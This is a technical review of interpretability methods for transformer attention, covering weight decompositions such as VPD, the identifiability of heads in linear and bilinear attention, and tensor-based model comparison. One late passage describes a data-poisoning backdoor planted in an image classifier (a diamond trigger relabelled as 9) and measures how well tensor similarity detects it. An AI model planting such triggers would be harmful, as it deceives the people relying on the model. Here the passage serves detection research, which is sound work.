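This is good causal evidence that several heads use the same pair of read directions. The sharing is less surprising than it sounds, because a head that attends by distance alone needs a query and a key that hardly depend on the token. If all token vectors share some nearly constant component, every head can read both from it. The heads would then almost have to share $u_q$ and $u_k$, but each would have its own $v_q^h$ and $v_k^h$, and so its own preferred distances.

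Query subcomponent 316 also pairs with key subcomponent 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they make heads attend to the most recent boundary in the text. Head 4 can attend to a boundary many tokens back, while heads 0 and 5 attend to closer ones. Information about that boundary could help the model close a bracket or continue a list.

Other pairs interact in far fewer heads. Query subcomponent 308 responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and key subcomponent 218 responds to the word "it". Their interaction is strong in head 3, weaker in head 5 and almost absent elsewhere. The pair detects phrases like "it is", with some false positives, since a verb can also attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

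Some of the evidence comes from a plot in which Bushnaq and colleagues rescale the interaction strengths separately for each head, on the grounds that softmax makes differences of scale irrelevant. However, softmax cancels a constant added to every score, but not a change of scale. Doubling scores of 0 and 1.1, for example, moves the weights from about 1/4 and 3/4 to 1/10 and 9/10. Because of the rescaling, a head whose interactions are all weak can look as involved as any other. The removal experiments don't have this problem.

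The sharing seems limited to the queries and keys. After weighting directions by how much real tokens vary along them, the researchers found that the subspaces the heads' OV matrices read from were about as similar as random ones or slightly less similar. The subspaces the heads write to were about as similar as random ones or slightly more similar. The researchers suggest capacity as a possible reason, since a head of dimension 128 can carry only 128 numbers from the previous token, and several heads with the same attention pattern can carry more.

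### What each method preserves

| Method | Attention patterns | Weights | What training tries to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token transcoder | Uses the original ones | New read and write directions | The layer's output, or the token vectors after the layer |
| Lorsa | Learns new ones | All new | The attention layer's output |
| VPD | Follow from the subcomponents that remain | Splits the original ones | The model's final predictions, under ablation |

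A multi-token transcoder reuses the original heads' attention patterns, so it can't misrepresent where they attend, but it doesn't explain those patterns. Lorsa does explain its own patterns, and these may differ from the ones the model uses to get the same output. Bushnaq and colleagues object to replacement models in general for this reason. A replacement with more capacity than the original can learn a different computation, and Lorsa has eight times as many parameters as the layer it replaces.

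VPD splits the original weights into rank-one matrices and a remainder. Any set of rank-one matrices adds up to the weights if the remainder is included, so the sum is not evidence for a particular set of parts. The evidence has to come from the ablations and from the small effect of removing the remainder, which raises the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72.

### Objections and replies

**Reconstruction error.** Keeping each VPD subcomponent only in proportion to its predicted importance raises the loss to 2.99, which the target model had reached after 9.4% of its training compute. So the subcomponents predicted to suffice on each token give a noticeably worse model. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that few studies report this measure. The one comparison they know of is a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 and gave a loss matching 10% of GPT-4's training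 compute, while VPD decomposes all the attention and feed-forward layers at once. The reply is fair as a point about progress in the field, but VPD's target model is far smaller than GPT-4, and the decomposition still misses some of that model's computation.

The ablation test also fails if the search for harmful combinations of subcomponents runs long enough. The predictions diverge from the original by 0.83 after 20 search steps and by 40 after 320 (in KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions). Some sets of "unimportant" subcomponents are therefore very important together. The researchers want more robustness but argue against requiring it to be complete, because an adversary can combine many tiny, individually harmless interferences into one large effect. They don't yet know how much robustness to require.

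Weaker tests can make too few subcomponents look sufficient. On "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small sufficient set without an adversary and found six subcomponents that raise this to 0.895. But when an adversary partly restores the other subcomponents in the most damaging way, the probability falls below 0.0005. When the search included the adversary, 150 subcomponents remained. Other work that trains masks without an adversary may have the same problem, including Ahmad and colleagues' work with masks on singular directions.

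The parts that all three methods find depend on the training objective. Each objective rewards sparsity, so the methods will find sparse parts to the extent that any exist. VPD's objective also favours terms that cross heads. If six heads read the same direction on every token, one shared subcomponent counts as one active part, while six separate ones count as six. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their penalties are stand-ins for simplicity and may not be the best ones.

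Sparse autoencoders and transcoders tend to split features further when given more capacity. But when the researchers varied VPD's capacity from half to four times the original, the number of subcomponents in use hardly changed. This suggests that something in the model limits their number, though it doesn't prove that the subcomponents are the same each time. On MLP layers, VPD also needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same loss when each method used its standard objective. That advantage disappeared with matched objectives, although VPD was more robust on objectives it wasn't trained for.

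A model with four layers may just be easy to split. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, ran VPD on one matrix from each of three larger models. In their test, a language model is given four texts on which a component is active and one on which it isn't, and must pick the odd one out, so chance is 0.20. VPD scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small, 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on the attention output matrix of a layer in Qwen-3-8B. Counting a component as active only above an importance of 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues recommend, didn't help on Gemma or Qwen. These results are discouraging and are the best evidence so far on whether VPD scales, though they come from one outside attempt, on single matrices, by researchers with a competing method.

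Cao and colleagues argue that weights alone don't determine the parts, and that in a deep network the model's final output is too remote to serve as the training signal. Their method learns a sparse autoencoder and a weight decomposition together, with one component for each feature, and trains the components to reproduce the output of the matrix itself. It scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57 in the same test. It drops VPD's requirements that the parts sum to the weights and survive ablation in any combination, because adding them gave mixed or worse results.

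They also applied it to all 72 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 small, using 442,368 components. In inhibition head 8.6, deleting one query component and one key component from the weights largely removed the attention pattern that causes later heads to avoid a particular name. By the same algebra as for VPD, such a pair is a single CP term of the QK tensor. Its loadings on the other eleven heads would show whether those heads also use the pair.

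## Attention with the softmax removed or held fixed

The QK tensor affects a layer's output only through softmax, so a QK term doesn't contribute a fixed amount to that output. Without softmax, the output is a polynomial in the token vectors, and a single tensor of weights holds all its coefficients. Some researchers train language models without softmax because they can compare these models exactly from the weights. Others keep softmax but hold its output fixed for one text at a time. This also gives a single tensor, but the tensor depends on the text.

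### The fourth-order tensor

Linear attention uses the scores themselves as attention weights. Leaving out the causal mask and the factor $1/\sqrt r$, the output for token $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_h\sum_j \big(x_i\,W_{QK}^h\,x_j^\top\big)\,x_jW_{OV}^h.$$

Written out in coordinates, this becomes

$$y_{ic} = \sum_j\sum_{a,b,e} f_{abec}\;x_{ia}\,x_{jb}\,x_{je}, \qquad f_{abec} = \sum_h (W_{QK}^h)_{ab}\,(W_{OV}^h)_{ec}.$$

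The tensor $f$ has query, key, value and output modes, but no head mode, because it is already summed over heads. At GPT-2's size it would have about 348 billion entries. The text enters only through the sums $\sum_j x_{jb}x_{je}$, which form a $d\times d$ table whose size doesn't depend on the text's length. The layer's computation therefore grows linearly with the number of tokens, which is why this is called linear attention.

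Flattening each QK matrix and each OV matrix gives vectors of $d^2$ numbers. If we reshape $f$ into a $d^2\times d^2$ matrix, with rows indexed by query and key and columns indexed by value and output, it is a sum of $H$ outer products of these vectors, one for each head, so its rank is at most $H$.

The usual problem with sums of outer products follows. For any invertible $H\times H$ matrix $M$, with $N = M^{-\top}$, the replacement

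$$W_{QK}^h \to \sum_g m_{hg}W_{QK}^g, \qquad W_{OV}^h \to \sum_g n_{hg}W_{OV}^g$$

leaves $f$ unchanged, and so leaves the layer's function unchanged. Here is a case with $d=2$ and two heads of dimension 1:

$$W_{QK}^1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_{OV}^1 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_{QK}^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_{OV}^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

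Let $x=(1,2)$ attend to $y=(3,1)$. Head 1 has a score of 3 and contributes $3\cdot(1,0)$. Head 2 has a score of 2 and contributes $2\cdot(0,3)$. The total is $(3,6)$. Next, replace the QK matrices by their sum and difference, and the OV matrices by half their sum and half their difference. The scores are now 5 and 1, and the output is

$$5\cdot(\tfrac12,\tfrac32) + 1\cdot(\tfrac12,-\tfrac32) = (3,6).$$

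Tran, Vo and colleagues proved that softmax rules out such trades, and *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) shows that this holds even for an observer who sees only one number at the last token.

In linear attention, only the rank limit distinguishes individual heads from mixtures of them. The sum and the difference in the example both have rank 2, so a head of dimension 1 can't represent them. More generally, if the concatenated $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have independent columns, a mixture of $n$ heads has a QK matrix of rank $nr$, so only multiples of a single head stay within rank $r$. Designers choose the head dimension $r$ mostly for computational efficiency. If $r=d$, the rank limit would rule out no mixtures, and the question of what a particular head does would have no meaningful answer.

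### Keys and values read the same token

The rank limit settles less than it seems to, because the function doesn't determine $f$. The entries $f_{abec}$ and $f_{aebc}$ multiply the same product $x_{jb}x_{je}$, since the key and the value come from the same token. Only their average,

$$s_{abec} = \tfrac12\,(f_{abec}+f_{aebc}),$$

affects the output.

A head of dimension 1 contributes $(x\cdot q)(y\cdot k)(y\cdot v)\,w$, and exchanging $k$ and $v$ does not change this product. We therefore cannot tell from the product which direction determines where the head attends and which determines what it copies. In head 1 of the example, the exchange lowers the score from 3 to 1 and raises the copied amount from 1 to 3.

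After this exchange, both heads in the example have the same key direction. Every mixture of their QK matrices then has rank 1, so the rank limit no longer singles out any heads either. What the layer computes is $y_1y_2\,x$, the attending token multiplied by a number, and there is no natural way to divide that between two heads. (The symmetric part $s$, reshaped like $f$, has rank 4 here. Its rank doesn't give the number of heads.)

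Keys and values are harder to exchange in larger heads. In a head of dimension $r$, the exchange pairs each of the $r$ query directions with each of the $r$ value directions, so the result would typically need $r^2$ heads, or 4,096 for $r=64$. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) proves that for a single head with a nonzero output, the exchange is possible only when the QK and OV matrices both have rank 1. Otherwise the function determines both matrices, up to multiplying one by a nonzero constant and dividing the other by it. The paper leaves layers with several heads to future work.

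They also study stacks of single-head layers without residual connections, the paths that add a layer's input to its output. For typical weights, rescalings and changes of coordinates are again the only ways to change the weights without changing the stack's output. They conjectured that normalising the attention weights, as softmax does, removes the rescalings. In *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, Konda (2026) proved this for softmax without a causal mask.

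### An early design without softmax

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Tensorized Transformer for Language Modeling*, dropped the softmax to make models smaller. They took the queries, keys and values themselves as factors:

$$a_{ijm} = \sum_{t=1}^{R} g_t\,Q_{it}\,K_{jt}\,V_{mt}.$$

This is a CP decomposition, but its factors are activations, so the tensor describes one text rather than the weights. The tensor's three indices run over token positions.

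The design's several heads share $Q$, $K$ and $V$ and differ only in the numbers $g_t$. The layer averages the heads' tensors, which is the same as averaging the $g$'s because the other factors are shared, so two heads can't represent anything that one can't. Adding a second head still lowered perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, from 57.9 to 49.8. The gain must come from how the models trained. Both versions had 12 million parameters, while a Transformer-XL with 24 million reached 54.5.

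Summing the tensor over $j$ doesn't recover standard attention, although Ma and colleagues say it does. Their proof replaces the softmax with a normalisation factor, which changes the function. Serret and colleagues point out that the design doesn't keep attention weights positive or make the output an average of values. The sum doesn't recover linear attention either, because it adds up all the keys before combining them with any value, whereas in attention each token's key determines how much that token's value counts.

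### Bilinear attention

More recent designs stay closer to ordinary attention. Bilinear attention gives each head two QK matrices and multiplies the two scores:

$$A_{ij} = \big(x_i\,W_{QK,1}\,x_j^\top\big)\big(x_i\,W_{QK,2}\,x_j^\top\big).$$

The output is a polynomial of degree five, because the attending token appears twice and the attended token appears three times, including once as the value. If two tokens score 3 and 1 in both patterns, their weights are 9 and 1, so the product is more selective than either pattern alone. But two strongly negative scores also give a large positive weight.

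The second pattern also makes heads harder to mix. The weights of the layer now form

$$\sum_h W_{QK,1}^h\otimes W_{QK,2}^h\otimes W_{OV}^h.$$

With each matrix flattened into a vector, this is a CP decomposition of a three-way tensor with $H$ terms. If each of the three sets of matrices is linearly independent, all three k-ranks are $H$. Kruskal's condition, $3H\ge 2H+2$, then holds for any layer with at least two heads, so the terms are unique up to order and scale, even without a rank limit. In linear attention the same array is only a matrix, which is why the heads could be mixed there without changing it. As before, the function determines only the symmetric part of the tensor, so the uniqueness of these terms doesn't by itself prove that the function determines the heads.

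Bilinear attention keeps the computational advantage of linear attention. A product of two dot products in $r$ dimensions is one dot product in $r^2$ dimensions, so each head can summarise all previous tokens in an $r^2\times r$ table. For $r=64$, the table holds 262,144 numbers, as many as an ordinary head's cache of keys and values holds after 2,048 tokens.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe transformers with bilinear attention and bilinear feed-forward layers as comparable to standard ones on language tasks. In training runs at about 500 million parameters, a model with both changes needed roughly 4% more batches of text than a standard one to reach the same loss. Bilinear attention accounted for nearly all of the increase. The comparison is rough, since bilinear attention's second set of queries and keys added about 10% more parameters, and the model still normalised its queries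 and keys, which isn't a polynomial operation. Variants at the size of GPT-2 small did much worse, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for softmax at that size. The result at 500 million parameters is encouraging, but it gives little indication of how the gap would change in much larger models.

### Comparing polynomial models by their weights

For polynomial models, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues can define a similarity that depends on the function and needs no data. If $\mathbf A$ and $\mathbf B$ are the weight tensors of two models, their tensor similarity is

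$$\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf A,\mathbf B) = \frac{\langle \mathbf A\,|\,\mathbf M\,|\,\mathbf B\rangle}{\|\mathbf A\|_{\mathbf M}\,\|\mathbf B\|_{\mathbf M}}.$$

This is a cosine similarity in which $\mathbf M$ sets how much each combination of entries counts. $\mathbf M$ is chosen so that the numerator equals the average dot product of the two models' outputs when the input coordinates are independent standard normal variables. For polynomials, a formula gives this average from the weights without sampling.

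Comparing raw tensors can make identical functions look unrelated, because the same function can be stored as different tensors. For example, $x_1x_2$ can be stored as $e_1\circ e_2$ or as $e_2\circ e_1$, which have a cosine similarity of zero. Averaging over the order of the input slots turns both into the same symmetric tensor, and each polynomial of a given degree has exactly one symmetric tensor. Using normal inputs also accounts for how much the outputs of different functions agree. The functions $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ have perpendicular symmetric tensors, but their outputs tend to agree because both are never negative. Their similarity on normal inputs is $1/3$, because $x_1^2x_2^2$ averages 1 and $x_1^4$ averages 3.

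The similarity is 1 exactly when one model's output is a positive multiple of the other's on every input. A test on a finite set of inputs can't guarantee this.

For deep models, a similarity of 1 still proves that two models agree up to scale, but a low score doesn't prove that they differ. This is because averaging over all the input slots of a deep model takes too much computation, so the method symmetrises each layer separately. Suppose two networks each have a first layer that computes $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$. One then multiplies $x_1^2$ by $x_2^2$, and the other squares $x_1x_2$. They compute the same function, but the layer-by-layer calculation gives them a similarity of 0.

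The experiments on images and arithmetic use a single bilinear layer without attention, so this problem doesn't arise in them. One model learned to add numbers modulo 113. It fitted its training examples almost immediately, and much later its accuracy on unseen examples jumped from chance to perfect. Comparing checkpoints by tensor similarity showed that the weights kept reorganising after the jump. This matches what is known about the task, as the frequencies the model uses to represent numbers settled only near the end of training.

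The backdoor experiment is a harder test because ordinary evaluation misses the change. The researchers trained a classifier on photographs of house numbers, then added a small black diamond to 10% of the training images and labelled those images as 9. The trigger eventually worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. Each measure's score was the average similarity between checkpoints from the same phase minus the average similarity between checkpoints from before the backdoor and those from after it.

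| Measure | Gap between the two phases |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detects the change without the trigger, and the score for a single output shows which digit the backdoor affects. Someone who already knows the trigger does better by testing it. The method also needs a checkpoint from before the attack, and it can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. For example, the score for one digit also dropped when the researchers retrained a similar classifier without any 9s, and it recovered when they put the 9s back.

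Only the language model has attention. It has two layers of eight bilinear heads, no feed-forward layers and 2.9 million parameters, and the researchers saved 101 checkpoints while it trained on about 3.9 billion tokens. The existing measures mostly separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest, while tensor similarity divided training into several phases with sharp transitions between them. The model's predictions of common short word sequences also kept changing through most of training, which makes it plausible that the phases are real. But because the model has two layers, some of the transitions could in principle be rearrangements that barely changed the function it computes.

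Normally distributed inputs also represent text poorly, because they vary equally in every direction, while token vectors vary mostly along a few hundred directions. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues checked their measure against the similarity of actual outputs on nine kinds of input in a toy task. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of them. It fell to 0.61 when one of the four input coordinates was constant, because the weights applied to that coordinate affected the measure even though they didn't matter for the answer. Token vectors in a language model are closer to this case than to the other eight.

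### Freezing the softmax instead

Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, keep the softmax and treat its output as a constant, as Elhage and colleagues did in their thought experiment. With the patterns $A^h$ from one text held fixed, an attention layer is the linear map

$$\sum_h A^h\otimes W_{OV}^h,$$

written here in the row-vector convention. Atad and colleagues make the other parts of the model linear in the same way, by recording the scale that each normalisation layer divides by and the ratio of output to input at each nonlinearity. Multiplying all these maps together gives one tensor with an entry for each pair of input and output coordinates. For 128 tokens in BERT-base, that is about 9.7 billion entries.

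Multiplying each $d\times d$ slice by the actual input and output vectors makes it readable by reducing it to one number for each pair of tokens. Apart from biases, these numbers add up to the squared length of the output, so they divide all of it among the input tokens. Earlier methods that combine attention patterns across layers leave out some parts of the model.

The scores can also be used to identify influential tokens fairly well. When Atad and colleagues hid tokens in order from highest to lowest score, BERT's final representation changed by 0.158 on their summary measure, compared with less than 0.09 when they used rankings from earlier methods. Their method also did best on image classifiers. On models that predict the next token, it ranked first or second, but the results were less clear.

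The QK matrices affect this tensor only through the attention patterns they produced on that text, so two models with different QK matrices would have the same tensor if their patterns and other weights were the same. Also, many linear maps give the right output on a single input, and Atad and colleagues say they chose some of the steps for simplicity.

They support the method with a bound on its error when the input changes from $X$ to $X+\epsilon$. If $F$ is the model and $T_X$ the frozen map, then

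$$\|T_X(X+\epsilon)-F(X+\epsilon)\| \;\le\; \|T_X\|\,\|\epsilon\| + \|F(X+\epsilon)-F(X)\|.$$

The bound is true but weak. Its last term alone is the error from assuming that the output doesn't change at all, so the bound doesn't show that the frozen map is more accurate than that assumption. Freezing the patterns ignores how the scores change with the input. In linear attention, for instance, making all the token vectors 1% longer makes the output about 3% longer, but the map with frozen patterns predicts 1%.

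Averages of these maps can still be useful. In a billion-parameter model, Atad and colleagues averaged the tensors from three examples of a relation, such as profession to workplace, and applied the average to new examples. For most relations, this matched the model's own answers more often than an earlier linear method did, though for a few, both methods were close to guessing.

### What carries over to standard transformers

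The fourth-order tensor does describe a softmax layer approximately when the scores are small. For a row of $N$ scores $s_{ij}$ with average $\bar s_i$,

$$A_{ij} \approx \frac1N\,\big(1 + s_{ij} - \bar s_i\big),$$

which is a plain average over the tokens plus a centred form of linear attention. In this range heads become nearly mixable again. If one head scores two tokens $(0,\,0.2)$ and another scores them $(0,0)$, their average weight on the second token is 0.52492. A head with the average scores, $(0,\,0.1)$, gives 0.52498. So softmax does determine the QK matrices of heads with weak scores in principle, but anyone working from the model's outputs would need extreme precision to recover them. Konda finds a similar loss of sensitivity in stacks of single heads as their queries and keys shrink towards zero, and it gets worse with depth.

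Heads that attend sharply are outside this range. For a score of 5, the exponential is 148, while its degree-five polynomial approximation gives 91, and dividing by the sum over the row isn't a polynomial operation. Tensor similarity therefore can't be computed for a standard transformer, and its guarantee doesn't carry over. It is less needed within a single softmax layer, because for typical weights the layer's function determines each head's QK and OV matrices, so one can match heads and compare those matrices directly. Standard transformers lack an equivalent for computations that run through several layers.

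Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suggest using polynomial models as test beds for interpretability, even if nobody adopts them at scale. They suit this purpose well because researchers can check a proposed decomposition against the model's whole function instead of a sample of texts. A mechanism found in a polynomial model is still only a hypothesis about GPT-2. A bilinear head can give a token negative weight, which a softmax head can't, while a softmax head can easily put almost all its weight on one token, which is much harder with a bilinear head.
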